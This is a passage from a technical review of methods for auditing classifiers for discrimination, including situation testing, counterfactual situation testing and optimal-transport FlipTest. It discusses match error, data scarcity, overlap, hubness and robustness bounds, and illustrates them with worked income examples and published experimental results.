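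The interval is also unreliable for small k. In one of Alvarez and Ruggieri's cases, each neighbourhood had 16 people, and the model refused everyone in the woman's neighbourhood and nobody in the man's. The formula then gives a lower limit of exactly 1, which wrongly implies that 32 decisions leave no uncertainty. Alvarez and Ruggieri point readers to exact methods for small samples.

### Searching around a causally adjusted counterpart

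Situation testing compares the woman with men who resemble her as she is. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), who introduced counterfactual situation testing in an earlier paper of the same name, object that this comparison is unfair if being a woman lowered her salary. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) had already brought causal inference into situation testing in *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, but Alvarez and Ruggieri class that method with the original because it changes a person's group and holds everything else equal.

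Their own method still uses the women most similar to the woman being tested, but it selects the men who are most similar to a male version of her. The auditor generates this male version with a causal model, using the same three steps as in counterfactual fairness. In their example, a bank refuses a woman with a salary of $35,000 and about $7,000 in her account. The causal model gives her male version a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852, so the auditor compares the women similar to her with men who have roughly those amounts.

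Moving the centre doesn't guarantee a different result. In the experiments, the bank lends if the salary plus five times the balance exceeds $225,000. This woman's total is about $70,000 and her male version's about $120,000, so the bank would refuse both.

This comparison uses only decisions about real applicants, so an auditor with access to the logs can make it. An optional version adds the woman and her generated counterpart to their neighbourhoods, which requires a query to get the decision on the counterpart. Both versions require a causal model. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that there is no ground truth for one, and want the people involved in a dispute to agree on it. If the agreed equations exaggerate the effect of sex on salary, the method will compare women with men who are too well paid and find too many cases of discrimination.

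The method was designed for indirect discrimination under EU law. In the experiments, the model never receives the protected attribute, so a positive result is evidence about proxies for it. A bank could still reply that it needs to know an applicant's salary.

### What the experiments found

Alvarez and Ruggieri tested the methods on two datasets. One contains 5,000 invented loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The researchers lowered the women's salaries by an average of about $15,000 and their balances by an average of about $5,700. The other contains the 21,790 law students from the survey that Kusner and colleagues used, with an invented admission rule based on the entry requirements of Yale's law school. The table shows how many people each method identifies as potential cases. Counterfactual fairness here means comparing each person directly with their generated counterpart, a comparison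 that doesn't depend on k.

| Group tested | k | Situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans: women | 15 | 55 | 288 | 376 |
| | 250 | 204 | 534 | 376 |
| Law school: non-white applicants | 15 | 33 | 256 | 231 |
| | 250 | 78 | 503 | 231 |
| Law school: women | 15 | 77 | 78 | 56 |
| | 250 | 484 | 493 | 56 |
| Law school: non-white women | 15 | 14 | 130 | 113 |
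| | 250 | 29 | 199 | 113 |

A higher count isn't necessarily more accurate, although Alvarez and Ruggieri present the higher counts as an advantage of their method. The loan model ignores sex, so a man and a woman with the same salary and balance always get the same decision. All 55 cases that situation testing found must therefore come from differences between the neighbourhoods, as in the example of the woman earning 48. The averages that Alvarez and Ruggieri report support this. For these cases, salary plus five times the balance averages $224,837 in the women's neighbourhoods and $227,919 in the men's, just below and just above the $225,000 cut-off.

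The researchers wrote the equations behind the loan data, so counterfactual fairness should be good at identifying which of the women refused loans would have been accepted as men. It finds 376. Counterfactual situation testing finds 288 cases of discrimination at k = 15, or 420 if the woman and her generated counterpart are included in the comparison. The 420 include all 376 and another 44 women for whom the model makes the same decision whether they are women or men. Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that counterfactual fairness misses discrimination in these 44 cases, because one comparison near the cut-off may not represent how the model treats similar women. That is a good reason to examine the model's decisions near the cut-off, but it would be a weak basis for any of the 44 to complain, since she would have got the same decision as a man.

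The counts also rise with k. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that as k grows, the neighbourhoods come to include everyone, and Δp approaches the overall gap between the groups. The rise therefore has little to do with better detection. The loan model refused 60.9 percent of women and 39.2 percent of men, so with neighbourhoods that large, Δp would be about 0.22 for every woman, and all 1,712 would count as cases. An auditor should report results for several values of k and be suspicious of a finding that appears only at large ones.

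In the law-school data at k = 15, adjusting for race makes a large difference (256 cases against 33) and adjusting for sex makes almost none (78 against 77). This suggests that the causal equations barely change the women's records. Gower's distance also weights features very differently from the admission rule it is meant to test. It gives grade average and admission test score equal weight, but the test score mostly decides admission. The rule adds 0.6 times the grade average to 0.4 times the test score, so a perfect 4.0 average contributes only 2.4 points, while a top test score of 48 contributes 19.2. An applicant's nearest neighbour may therefore have very similar grades but a noticeably different test score.

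For non-white women, the result depends on how the auditor combines race and sex. When Alvarez and Ruggieri tested the two separately and required a positive result on both, they found eight cases at k = 15. When they treated "non-white woman" as a single group and compared its members with everyone else, they found 130. They take this as evidence that the law should recognise discrimination on a combination of attributes, known as intersectional discrimination, separately from discrimination on each attribute. But among the cases that only the combined test found, the average refusal rates for the two groups compared were 93 and 23 percent in the race test, and 96 and 94 percent in the sex test. Most of these women would have had a strong case on race alone, but the separate tests excluded them because they didn't also have a positive result on sex. The experiment is good evidence against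 requiring both results, but it doesn't show a distinct harm from the combination itself.

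## Pairing whole groups by optimal transport

Nearest-neighbour matching finds each woman's counterpart separately, so it can use one man several times and leave another out. Optimal transport pairs the two groups as wholes. With n women and n men, the auditor considers every way of giving each woman a different man and keeps the one with the lowest total distance. Formally, the optimal transport map is the one-to-one function f from the women to the men that minimises

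(1/n) × [c(x₁, f(x₁)) + c(x₂, f(x₂)) + … + c(xₙ, f(xₙ))]

where xᵢ is the i-th woman's record and c is the cost of pairing two records. Black and colleagues, whose FlipTest method brought optimal transport to fairness testing, add up the absolute differences between the features and square the sum.

Suppose again that a model ignores sex and accepts anyone who earns at least 50 thousand. Four women and four men apply. The men earn 35, 53, 60 and 80 thousand.

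| Woman's income | Decision | Nearest man | Flip | Man by transport | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | refused | 35 | none | 35 | none |
| 42 | refused | 35 | none | 53 | F+ |
| 48 | refused | 53 | F+ | 60 | F+ |
| 55 | accepted | 53 | none | 80 | none |

The net flip rate is 25 percent with nearest neighbours and 50 percent with transport. With a single feature, transport pairs people by rank, so the second-poorest woman is matched with the second-poorest man even if another man's income is closer to hers. *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example of a 5'4" woman whose counterpart might be a 5'10" man. A swap test would leave her height unchanged.

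A flip under transport therefore doesn't mean that the model treated two similar people differently. In one experiment, Black and colleagues invented two groups of 10,000 people, with an average of three prior arrests in the first group and one in the second. Their model used the same rule for everyone. It rated people with no arrests low risk, people with two or more high risk, and people with exactly one at random. FlipTest found 2,572 people in the first group whom the model rated high risk and their counterparts low risk, and nobody in the opposite position. All 2,572 had more arrests than their counterparts, by 1.44 on average. Black and colleagues suggest comparing people with similar records when a feature can justify a difference in treatment, and using transport when it can't.

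If the groups differ in size, not everyone can be paired one to one, but the auditor can divide a person's weight among several matches. With 40 women and 15 men, each man is matched to a total of 40/15, or about 2.7, women, and a woman may be matched partly to one man and partly to another. Transport therefore uses every man equally, but the audit still has data on only 15 men.

### When the counterpart is also a causal one

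The man who ranks the same among men as a woman does among women seems much like the person she would have been as a man. De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, prove that the optimal transport match and the causal counterfactual coincide under certain causal models, including the common linear additive ones, when the cost is the squared straight-line distance. FlipTest uses a different cost, so the result doesn't carry over directly when there are several features. An auditor who doesn't know the causal model also can't check whether the result covers it.

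Black and colleagues compared the two approaches on the law-school data, using a model that predicts whether a student will finish the first year in the top half of the class. Using transport, they found 835 Black applicants whom the model placed in the bottom half while placing their white counterparts in the top half. Using the causal equations of Kusner and colleagues, they found 811. The model placed no Black applicant in the top half, so every flip had to go in the same direction, which makes the agreement less impressive.

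### The net count is the gap between the groups

FlipTest calls F−, the women who did better than their counterparts, the positive "flipset" and F+ the negative one, so the signs are reversed. The labels are easy to mix up, and a table in the FlipTest paper appears to swap them for one experiment. They also depend on which output is coded as 1. If 1 means "high risk", the positive flipset contains the people who did worse than their counterparts.

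The net flip rate, as always, is the counterparts' acceptance rate minus the women's. With equal groups and an exact map, each man serves as a counterpart exactly once, so the counterparts' acceptance rate is simply the men's, and the net count is zero if and only if the model accepts equally many women and men. Distance plays no part in this, and an auditor who paired people by drawing lots would get the same net count. The net figure is therefore a measure of the gap between the groups, which the auditor could have found by subtracting one acceptance rate from the other. It may be relevant to disparate impact, but it can't show disparate treatment. (Auditors who want a formal test of group gaps can find transport-based ones in *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (2020) and *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* (2021), which don't count flips at all.)

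The pairing adds information about who flips, which depends heavily on the map. Suppose a model accepts 3,000 of 10,000 women and 2,700 of 10,000 men. The total number of flips ranges from 300, if as many accepted women as possible are paired with accepted men, to 5,700, if none are. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the lower extreme in *Fairness Through Matching*. Whenever a model gives both groups the same distribution of scores, some transport map pairs every person with someone who has the same score, and so produces no flips.

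FlipTest pairs people across the two groups so that the total difference between paired people is as small as possible, then counts how often their decisions differ. Kim and colleagues instead pair people with the most similar scores, then measure how different the paired people are. For groups of equal size, this means ranking each group by score and matching rank to rank. A large difference means that the model equalises its results by giving similar scores to dissimilar people. Between two models with similar group gaps, they prefer the one with the smaller difference, because it also tends to limit unfairness within subsets such as the over-60s. They use optimal transport mainly to train fairer models, as does *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), but an auditor with access to scores could use the same measure.

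### Who flips, and how they differ from their counterparts

FlipTest produces a "transparency report" on each flipset. For each feature, the auditor subtracts the counterpart's value from the person's value and averages the differences over the flipset. A second average uses only the sign of each difference, which shows how consistently the feature moves in one direction. The report ranks the features by the absolute value of each average.

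Black and colleagues demonstrate this with the synthetic hiring data on hair length and work experience. They trained a model with an algorithm designed to equalise hiring rates, and it hired 30 percent of the women and 27 percent of the men. Among 10,000 women, the model refused 715 whose counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 whose counterparts it refused. The 715 had less work experience than their counterparts, by 1.3 standard deviations. The 1,215 had longer hair, by 1.6 standard deviations, and slightly less experience. A comparison of hiring rates would not have revealed that the model used hair length to raise the number of women hired, which disadvantaged short-haired applicants of both sexes.

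The same figures provide a check on the map. The net count is 500 in 10,000, or 5 percentage points in the women's favour, but the real gap was about 3. Under an exact map the two would be equal, so the men that FlipTest generated as counterparts can't have been quite like the real ones. The model hired about 25 percent of the generated men. Mapping the men to the women instead gave 774 and 1,075 flips, a gap of 3 points. Any auditor can make this comparison with no extra work, but a map that passes this check may still pair the wrong people, since even random pairs pass.

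The transparency report shows association, so the top-ranked feature can be one that has no effect on the model's output. In a variant of their policing experiment, Black and colleagues built a risk model from age, narcotics arrests and two measures of having been a victim of violence. The feature that changed most consistently across the flipset was the trend in recent criminal activity, which had no weight in the model. An auditor with query access can follow up by changing one feature at a time in the flipped records.

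### Why FlipTest replaced the exact map

Standard algorithms can find the exact map, but they become slow for large groups, and the map has no counterpart for anyone outside the sample. Black and colleagues also found the exact map unstable. They drew both groups from the same distribution, in which every feature had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so each person's ideal counterpart was an identical copy. They kept one person fixed and redrew everyone else 100 times, with 500 people in each group.

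When the fixed person was average on every feature, the counterpart varied far more from draw to draw under the exact map than under a neural approximation. When the fixed person was one standard deviation above average on every feature, the exact map's counterparts were too close to the average, and increasingly so as the number of features grew. This happens because extreme combinations are rare. About 16 percent of people exceed one standard deviation on a single feature, but only about one in 100 million does so on each of ten independent features. In a sample of 500, such a person is therefore paired with someone more ordinary. In an audit, this would pair strong female applicants with weaker men and weak ones with stronger men, producing flips in both directions even if the model ignored sex and the groups were identical.

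FlipTest therefore uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a woman's record into an invented man's. The discriminator D learns to give high scores to invented men and low scores to real ones. The generator tries to minimise

L_G = (1/n) Σ D(G(x)) + (λ/n) Σ c(x, G(x))

where both sums run over the women. The first term rewards the generator for producing men who pass as real, and the second for changing each woman's record as little as possible. The constant λ sets the balance between them. If the generator reproduced the real men exactly, the first term would be the same for every such generator, and minimising the loss would mean minimising the cost. The best generator would then be the exact transport map.

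This result is an odd reason to favor the GAN, because the exact map on a sample did poorly in the stability test. Black and colleagues explain that the exact map overfits because it must send each person to someone in the sample. The generator is more stable because it doesn't have to do this, and in practice its output never matches the real men perfectly.

The stability test also favoured the generator because the right answer was to leave each record unchanged, and the cost term penalises any change. A fairer test would use two groups that differ, with a known map between them.

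The exact map pairs real applicants, so the auditor needs only a log of past decisions. If a generator replaces the map, the auditor has to query the model, because the men it generates never applied and have no recorded decisions.

### Flips in a model that cannot discriminate

To see how many flips the method produces by mistake, Black and colleagues created two groups that differed on three features and had identical distributions on three others. They trained the model on only the three identically distributed features and used random labels, which gave it an irregular boundary between acceptance and refusal and made accidental flips more likely. A perfect map would have produced no flips. With 10,000 people drawn from each group, the GAN produced 167 in one direction and 148 in the other, or 3.2 percent of the group in total. The net rate was only 0.2 percent because the errors nearly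 cancelled.

The main case study uses the Strategic Subject List, a set of arrest records that Chicago compiled to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. Black and colleagues deliberately built a biased model from these records. It flags people as high risk based on youth and narcotics arrests, which correlate with race in these data. The model doesn't use race, so a swap test would find no bias. Of the 3,683 Black subjects it flagged, 1,290 had white counterparts it didn't flag. Of the 37,877 Black subjects it didn't flag, only 4 had white counterparts it flagged.

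The flips amount to 3.1 percent of the Black subjects, about the same as in the experiment where the right answer was zero. In Chicago, however, nearly all the flips go one way, and they affect 35 percent of the people flagged. This imbalance is again the net count, so comparing how often the model flags each group would have revealed it. Beyond that, the map showed that the flips fell mostly on younger people with many narcotics arrests, and its transparency report ranked narcotics arrests first, which was the feature the researchers had used to bias the model.

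This success relied on 41,560 Black and 16,465 white subjects, and even then the map was imprecise. A second GAN, which mapped the white subjects to Black counterparts, found 815 flips in the corresponding direction and 3 in the other. Net flips were 3.1 percent of the Black subjects under the first map and 4.9 percent of the white subjects under the second, although both rates estimate the same gap.

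With less data, the two maps gave conflicting results. Black and colleagues repeated the test on people with high original scores, a group of 5,335 Black subjects but only about 650 white ones (the paper gives both 629 and 659). Mapping Black subjects to white counterparts produced 216 flips against Black people and 102 against white people. Mapping in the other direction produced 190 flips, all against white people. The second result may be closer to the truth, because the white subjects in this group were all quite young and the model flags young people. An auditor who ran only the first map would probably have reported bias against Black people. The researchers say they didn't expect a good map from so few people, but many auditors have even fewer.

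### How much data a transport map needs

Hütter and Rigollet (2019), in *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps*, proved that without further assumptions, no method of estimating a transport map can guarantee an average squared error that shrinks faster than n^(−2/m), where n is the number of people in each group and m is the number of features. Balakrishnan, Manole and Wasserman (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps*, show that exact pairing already achieves this rate for five or more features, given some regularity in the true map. For new people, giving each one the counterpart of the most similar person in the sample works almost as well.

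The typical distance between the estimated and the true counterpart then shrinks as n^(−1/m), so halving it takes 2^m times as many people. If the two groups have smooth distributions, a method that exploits the smoothness can reduce this distance faster. The table compares the two cases, where "smooth" means roughly that the densities have two derivatives.

| Features | Increase in data needed to halve the error | The same, with smooth distributions |
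|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 8 | 256 times | 16 times |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 256 times |

The Chicago data have eight features, and a loan application may easily have twenty. The rates are worst-case and leave out constants, so they don't give the error in any particular audit. But they show that collecting a few hundred more applications may barely improve the pairs. With a single feature and smooth distributions, four times the data is enough.

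An auditor can't assume smoothness either. Application data contain yes-or-no fields and categories, which have no smooth density. If the men fall into separate clusters, such as part-time and full-time workers, the true map jumps between them, so two nearly identical women on either side of the jump have very different counterparts. According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, methods for quantifying the uncertainty of such maps "remain elusive" outside special cases.

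They also note that the error of an exact pairing typically comes more from bias than from variance, which fits the pull towards the average that Black and colleagues observed. An auditor who resamples the data and gets similar pairs each time therefore hasn't shown that the pairs are right.

### Why a neural map does not solve scarcity

Hütter and Rigollet's limit applies to every method that learns the map from samples, including neural networks. A network can do better only if its built-in bias toward smooth maps suits the data. *A Statistical Learning Perspective on Semi-dual Adversarial Neural Optimal Transport Solvers* (2025) makes a similar point for a related family of networks. It divides the map's error into a part due to the network's limits, which a larger network can reduce, and a part due to the finite sample.

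If only 15 men applied, the discriminator has only 15 real examples of men's applications, no matter how many men the generator produces. The generator can't learn from so few how often men combine a low income with a long time in the job. If it produces such men anyway, their frequency depends more on the network's design than on the applicants.

A small dataset also makes it hard to tell whether the generator is any good. Black and colleagues tuned theirs partly by the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of real and generated values for each feature. In the main Chicago test, this gap was below 0.06 for seven of the eight features. With 15 real men, even a perfect generator would show a gap of about 0.2 on average by chance, so the auditor could not distinguish it from a bad one.

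A more promising response is to make the problem smaller. The auditor can match on fewer features, at the risk of leaving out one that matters. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) instead builds the counterpart one feature at a time, following a causal graph the auditor supplies. The method might first move the woman's education to the same rank among men, then her income to the same rank among men with that education. Each step is a one-dimensional map with a simple formula, and the auditor can see what changed and why. However, the second step uses only men with a similar education, and each further cause in the graph narrows the group again. A group of 15 men may shrink to one or two.

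## How scarce data produces false and missed flips

If few men applied to the bank, a woman's nearest man may be quite unlike her. Comparing their decisions then mixes the model's response to sex with its response to everything else on which the two people differ. Let 1 stand for acceptance and 0 for refusal, x for the woman's features and x′ for the man's. The difference between the two decisions is the sum of two parts:

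f(x′, a) − f(x, d) = [f(x, a) − f(x, d)] + [f(x′, a) − f(x, a)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the sex on her application, which a swap test measures. The second is match error, the difference between her application and his when both say "male". The left-hand side is +1 for an F+ and −1 for an F−, so its average over all the women is the net flip rate. An auditor who has only a log can see the left-hand side but can't tell how much of it comes from each bracket.

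### Distance and the cut-off

A larger distance makes match error more likely, but only near the point where the decision changes. In the income example, the model accepts anyone earning at least 50 thousand. The women earning 30 thousand and 48 thousand are both 5 thousand away from their nearest man, but only the woman earning 48 thousand flips, because the cut-off lies between her income and his. The woman earning 72 thousand is 8 thousand away from her nearest man but does not flip, because both earn well above the cut-off.

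With one feature, the expected share of false flips is roughly the density of women near the cut-off times the average distance to the nearest man. If each $1,000 band around the cut-off contains 2 percent of the women, and the nearest man is $3,000 away on average, about 6 percent of the women will flip under a model that doesn't use sex. These flips don't cancel in the net rate, because with one feature and one neighbour they are all in the same direction within an audit.

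Adding more men to the data usually reduces false flips. If a fifth man applies who earns 47, he becomes the nearest man to the woman earning 48, the model refuses both, and the false flip disappears. But if he earns 49.5, he becomes the nearest man to both her and the woman earning 51. The first flip still disappears, but the model accepts the woman earning 51 and refuses him, which creates a flip in the opposite direction. Because there are so few people, this one applicant moves the net rate from 17 percent to −17 percent and reverses the apparent direction of the bias.

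Match error can also hide discrimination. Suppose a model requires an income of 50 from men and 55 from women. It rejects a woman earning 52, though it would accept a man with the same income. If the nearest man in the dataset earns 48, the model rejects him too, and the auditor sees no flip.

| Pair | Model's cut-off | Effect of sex | Match error | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 48, man 53 | 50 for everyone | 0 | +1 | F+ (false) |
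| Woman 52, man 48 | 50 for men, 55 for women | +1 | −1 | no flip (missed) |
| Woman 52, man 51 | 50 for men, 55 for women | +1 | 0 | F+ (real) |

### Why each extra feature is expensive

Suppose incomes span $100,000 and the log contains 1,000 men, with every combination of features equally common. A box that covers a share s of the range of each of m features contains 1,000 × s^m men on average. To expect one man in the box, the auditor needs s = 1,000^(−1/m).

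| Features matched | Width of the income band | Men needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 2,000 |
| 2 | $3,200 | 4,000 |
| 5 | $25,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | $50,000 | 1,024,000 |

With n men and m matching features, the typical distance from a woman to the nearest man shrinks as n^(−1/m), the same rate as for exact transport maps. Halving that distance takes twice as many men with one feature and 1,024 times as many with ten, even if the model uses only income. An auditor who doesn't know the model uses only income, and matches on nine other features to be safe, gets men whose incomes are much further from the women's than if they had matched on income alone.

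Real features are correlated, which makes the problem smaller than the table suggests. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) estimated the effective number of dimensions in 50 real datasets. A set of emails with 57 features had about 11 effective dimensions, and a chemical dataset with 166 features had about 7. Even seven dimensions is a lot for a log of a few hundred people, since halving the distance would take 128 times as many people.

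### What remains after averaging

*Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Abadie and Imbens, 2004) shows that, in general, match errors don't average out quickly enough over many pairs. The paper studies how economists estimate the effect of a treatment, such as job training, by matching each participant to similar non-participants. If the "treatment" is being a woman, this calculation gives the net flip rate with the sign reversed.

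They prove that the match error in the average is at most of order n^(−1/m), and that its expected value does not in general shrink faster than n^(−2/m). Sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2), so with five or more features, match error shrinks more slowly. With five features, 100 times as much data makes the sampling error ten times smaller but the expected match error only about six times smaller. The confidence interval then narrows faster than the match error shrinks, so a larger audit can be more likely to produce an interval that misses the true value. With a single feature, match error shrinks so fast that it is negligible in a large audit.

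The proof requires the people to be a random sample and the features to be continuous and fill a bounded region without gaps. Both groups must occur throughout that region, and the average decision must change smoothly with the features. A man and a woman with the same recorded features must also be comparable, which they are not if the model uses information missing from the log.

A yes-or-no decision jumps at the cut-off instead of changing smoothly. The n^(−1/m) bound should still apply to the average, because the share of women close enough to the cut-off to be affected shrinks in proportion to the distance. Categories and yes-or-no fields don't slow the rate, because a large enough sample contains exact matches on them. But Abadie and Imbens warn that in a small sample these fields can cause the same kind of bias as continuous features. Ten yes-or-no fields have 1,024 possible combinations,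 and many logs contain fewer men than that.

### When a few men serve as everyone's counterpart

In the income example, the man earning 53 is the nearest neighbour of three of the six women. If a loan officer overruled the model and refused him, the false F+ would disappear and the women earning 51 and 55 would each become an F−. That single decision would lower the net rate by 50 percentage points, from 17 percent to −33 percent.

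In Abadie and Imbens' formula, a man's contribution to the variance of the estimate is proportional to K², where K is the number of women who have him as their counterpart. A man who is the counterpart of ten women adds 100 times as much variance as a man who is the counterpart of one. The auditor can express this as an effective number of men, which is the square of the sum of the K's divided by the sum of their squares. In the income example, the four men are counterparts to 2, 3, 0 and 1 women, so the effective number is 36/14, or about 2.6. Reusing the same men matters whenever decisions vary among people with the same recorded features, as they do if the log omits something or loan officers intervene.

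Using each man only once would avoid the problem, but many women would get a worse match. *Simple and Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Abadie and Imbens, 2002) describes this as a choice between higher variance and higher bias.

Reuse gets worse with more features, even when there are plenty of people. Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 random points, listed the five nearest neighbours of each, and counted how often each point appeared on the lists. With 3 dimensions, the counts were nearly symmetric around their average of five, with a skewness of 0.12. The skewness rose to 1.5 with 20 dimensions and 5.4 with 100, as a few points, called hubs, appeared on very many lists. The researchers counted neighbours within one group, but the same should happen between groups, with the most average men becoming the counterparts of many women.

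A hub may be unlike the people it is matched with. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) gives an example with 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions. None was below 20 and most were around 25, so the nearest point was hardly nearer than the rest. A point slightly closer to the average than the others then becomes the nearest neighbour of many points, though it is far from all of them. Comparing each woman with every man within a fixed distance would avoid hubs, according to Radovanović and colleagues, but some women would have nobody to compare with.

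### Women who have no comparable men

Some women lack a close match because too few men applied, and others because no comparable men exist. If the log records maternity leave, a woman who took eight months of it will differ from her closest male match on that feature no matter how many men the auditor adds. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, and in a single small log it looks the same as scarcity.

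D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show that overlap becomes harder to satisfy as the number of features grows. Their strict version requires that the chance that a person with given features belongs to group d always lies between η and 1 − η, for some η above zero. As features are added, this forces the difference between the two groups' means, averaged over the features, towards zero, unless the features are strongly correlated. Men and women in lending data probably differ too much to meet this requirement.

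An auditor who leaves out a feature that the model uses creates a hidden mismatch, but including it makes group membership easier to predict and overlap less plausible, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also points out.

D'Amour and colleagues also prove that under strict overlap, no classifier can predict group membership with an accuracy above 1 − η, so a classifier can be used as a simple check for poor overlap. If it guesses applicants' sex correctly 95 percent of the time, there must be profiles for which one sex makes up at most 5 percent of people. Low accuracy doesn't show that overlap is good, because a classifier that does badly overall may still identify some applicants' sex with certainty. The check is also uninformative when one group is tiny, because calling everyone male is 96 percent accurate if 96 percent of applicants are men.

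An auditor who only looks for men to match to women needs only half of the condition. No profile can belong almost entirely to women, but it doesn't matter if some belong almost entirely to men.

If the auditor drops the women who have no comparable man, the result describes only the women who resemble men, and they may be the wrong group to study. For example, a model that penalises long career breaks does most of its harm to women who resemble few men, and those women are dropped first.

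### Which group is small

When an auditor matches each woman to the most similar man, the distance between them depends on the number of men, not the number of women. Suppose 40 women and 4,000 men applied, with similar distributions of five features. Each woman has 4,000 possible matches but each man has only 40, so a man's nearest match is typically 100^(1/5), or about 2.5, times as far away as a woman's. Starting from the women therefore gives less match error, although the test then rests on only 40 comparisons.

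A large supply of men helps less when there are many features. With ten features, the same advantage in numbers shrinks the distance only by a factor of 1.6. Abadie and Imbens show that match error becomes negligible next to sampling error if the number of men grows faster than the number of women raised to the power of half the number of features. To meet that condition with ten features, the number of men must grow more than 32-fold each time the number of women doubles.

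A small group d affects situation testing more, because the method also searches for similar women. With 40 women and k = 15, the women counted as "similar" to each woman make up more than a third of the other 39. Alvarez and Ruggieri describe a milder version of this problem in their law-school data, where 16 percent of applicants are non-white and 44 percent are women, so the search for similar non-white applicants has far fewer people to draw from.

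### When small errors change the neighbours

Data errors, such as rounded incomes and misreported job tenures, can change which people are nearest to each other. In *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, Maity (2026) works out when such errors affect audits that compare each person's decision with those of the k nearest people. Maity holds the model's decisions fixed, so any change in the audit result comes from a change in neighbours.

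The key quantity is the separation margin γ, the distance to the closest person outside the neighbourhood minus the distance to the furthest person inside it. If no record moves by more than ε, the distance between two records changes by at most 2ε, because both can move. The neighbours can therefore get 2ε further away while the others get 2ε closer, and the neighbourhood is certain to stay the same if

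γ > 4ε

No smaller multiple of ε would guarantee this.

If the neighbours do change, and the audit averages a score over them, then

change in the average ≤ (M/k) × |R|

Here M is the largest size the score for one pair can have, and |R| is the number of people in the old neighbourhood or the new one but not both. Replacing one neighbour adds two to |R|, since one person leaves and another enters.

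In the income example, the woman earning 48 thousand is 5 thousand away from the nearest man and 12 thousand away from the next, a margin of 7 thousand. Every income in the log could be wrong by up to 1.7 thousand without changing her counterpart. Her flip is still false, because a large margin shows that a match is stable but doesn't show that it is good.

Maity tested the theory on the Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing datasets, using ten neighbours per person. The table shows the results for the largest errors tried, with ε = 0.20 on standardised features.

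| | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods that stayed the same | 76.5% | 70.5% | 51.5% |
| Average \|R\| | 0.52 | 0.63 | 2.20 |
| Average change in score | 0.0024 | 0.0015 | 0.0043 |
| Bound on that change | 0.052 | 0.063 | 0.220 |

Nearly half of the neighbourhoods in COMPAS changed, but the scores moved by only 2 to 5 percent of what the bound allows. Most new neighbours presumably got the same decision as the people they replaced. Scores based on medians and trimmed means, which leave out extreme neighbours, were more stable than a score based on the worst neighbour.

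These results are less reassuring for a flip test on a small dataset. When the test uses one neighbour instead of ten, replacing that neighbour can create or remove a flip. The averages also include many people far from the cut-off, whose neighbours all get the same decision, so they are a poor guide to the few people near it who produce the flips. In Maity's work, neighbours can come from either group, whereas a flip test has to find them in the other group, where they are further away.

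### Tests on data with a known answer

The best way to check a nearest-neighbour measure is to apply it to data where the amount of discrimination is known. Three studies have done roughly this, all with thousands of records, so small samples alone don't explain their errors.

The model in Alvarez and Ruggieri's loan data ignores sex, so every case that situation testing found would be a false positive if taken as evidence that the model uses sex. Most of these cases also pass a significance test (44 of 55 at k = 15 and 148 of 204 at k = 250). The test allows for chance variation among the neighbours, but not for the female neighbours being slightly poorer than the male ones. In the 55 cases, the male neighbours' salaries were about 2 percent higher on average and their balances about 1 percent higher. That was enough for the model to refuse 59 percent of the female neighbours and 15 percent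 of the male ones.

Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection [Technical Report]*, tested whether bias detection misses discrimination. They built a model for the Adult data that refuses every woman and accepts every man, then examined each person's K nearest neighbours, drawn from both sexes. With K = 50, their method and an earlier one both missed about 10 percent of the women. With K = 100, neither missed any. The misses probably occurred because some of the smaller neighbourhoods contained few or no men, which is an overlap problem.

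This model is too extreme to show how match error hides discrimination. It accepts all men, so an ordinary flip test would find every woman's flip even if the log held only one man, however unlike her he was. Ayoobi and colleagues' third model is subtler but partly circular as a test. It refuses women whose neighbourhoods already show a gap under another model, which favours a method that looks for such gaps.

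Pappadà and Pauli (2022), in *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms*, added and removed discrimination against non-white people in Adult and in two New York datasets, on parole supervision and jail custody. To add it, they changed up to 10 percent of outcomes, from good to bad for non-white people and in some versions also from bad to good for white people. To remove it, they simulated new outcomes without using race, or shuffled race among the records. They compared a nearest-neighbour measure (k = 32) with one based on coarsened exact matching, which sorts features into bands and compares people in the same bands.

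The nearest-neighbour measure reacted less to these changes. Pappadà and Pauli suggest this is because it always averages over 32 people, while the exact-matching measure can use very small sets. In a second comparison, they changed the outcomes of people whose discrimination score passed a threshold, then assessed a classification tree's predictions. On the Adult dataset, the predictions were better when the scores came from the exact-matching measure, with a few exceptions.

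But the two measures compare different outcomes. Coarsened exact matching compares the person's own outcome with those of similar white people, so changing that outcome from good to bad lowers the person's score by exactly 1. The nearest-neighbour measure leaves out the person's own outcome and compares those of 32 similar non-white people and 32 similar white people, so it would react less to a few scattered changes even if every match were perfect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that averaging over many neighbours can hide isolated cases, but weaker evidence that exact matching finds better counterparts.

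## How much a small number of flips can show

If every pair is sound, as in a swap test on a deterministic model, there is no match error, but the auditor may still have data on only a few women. What their flips can show depends on the claim.

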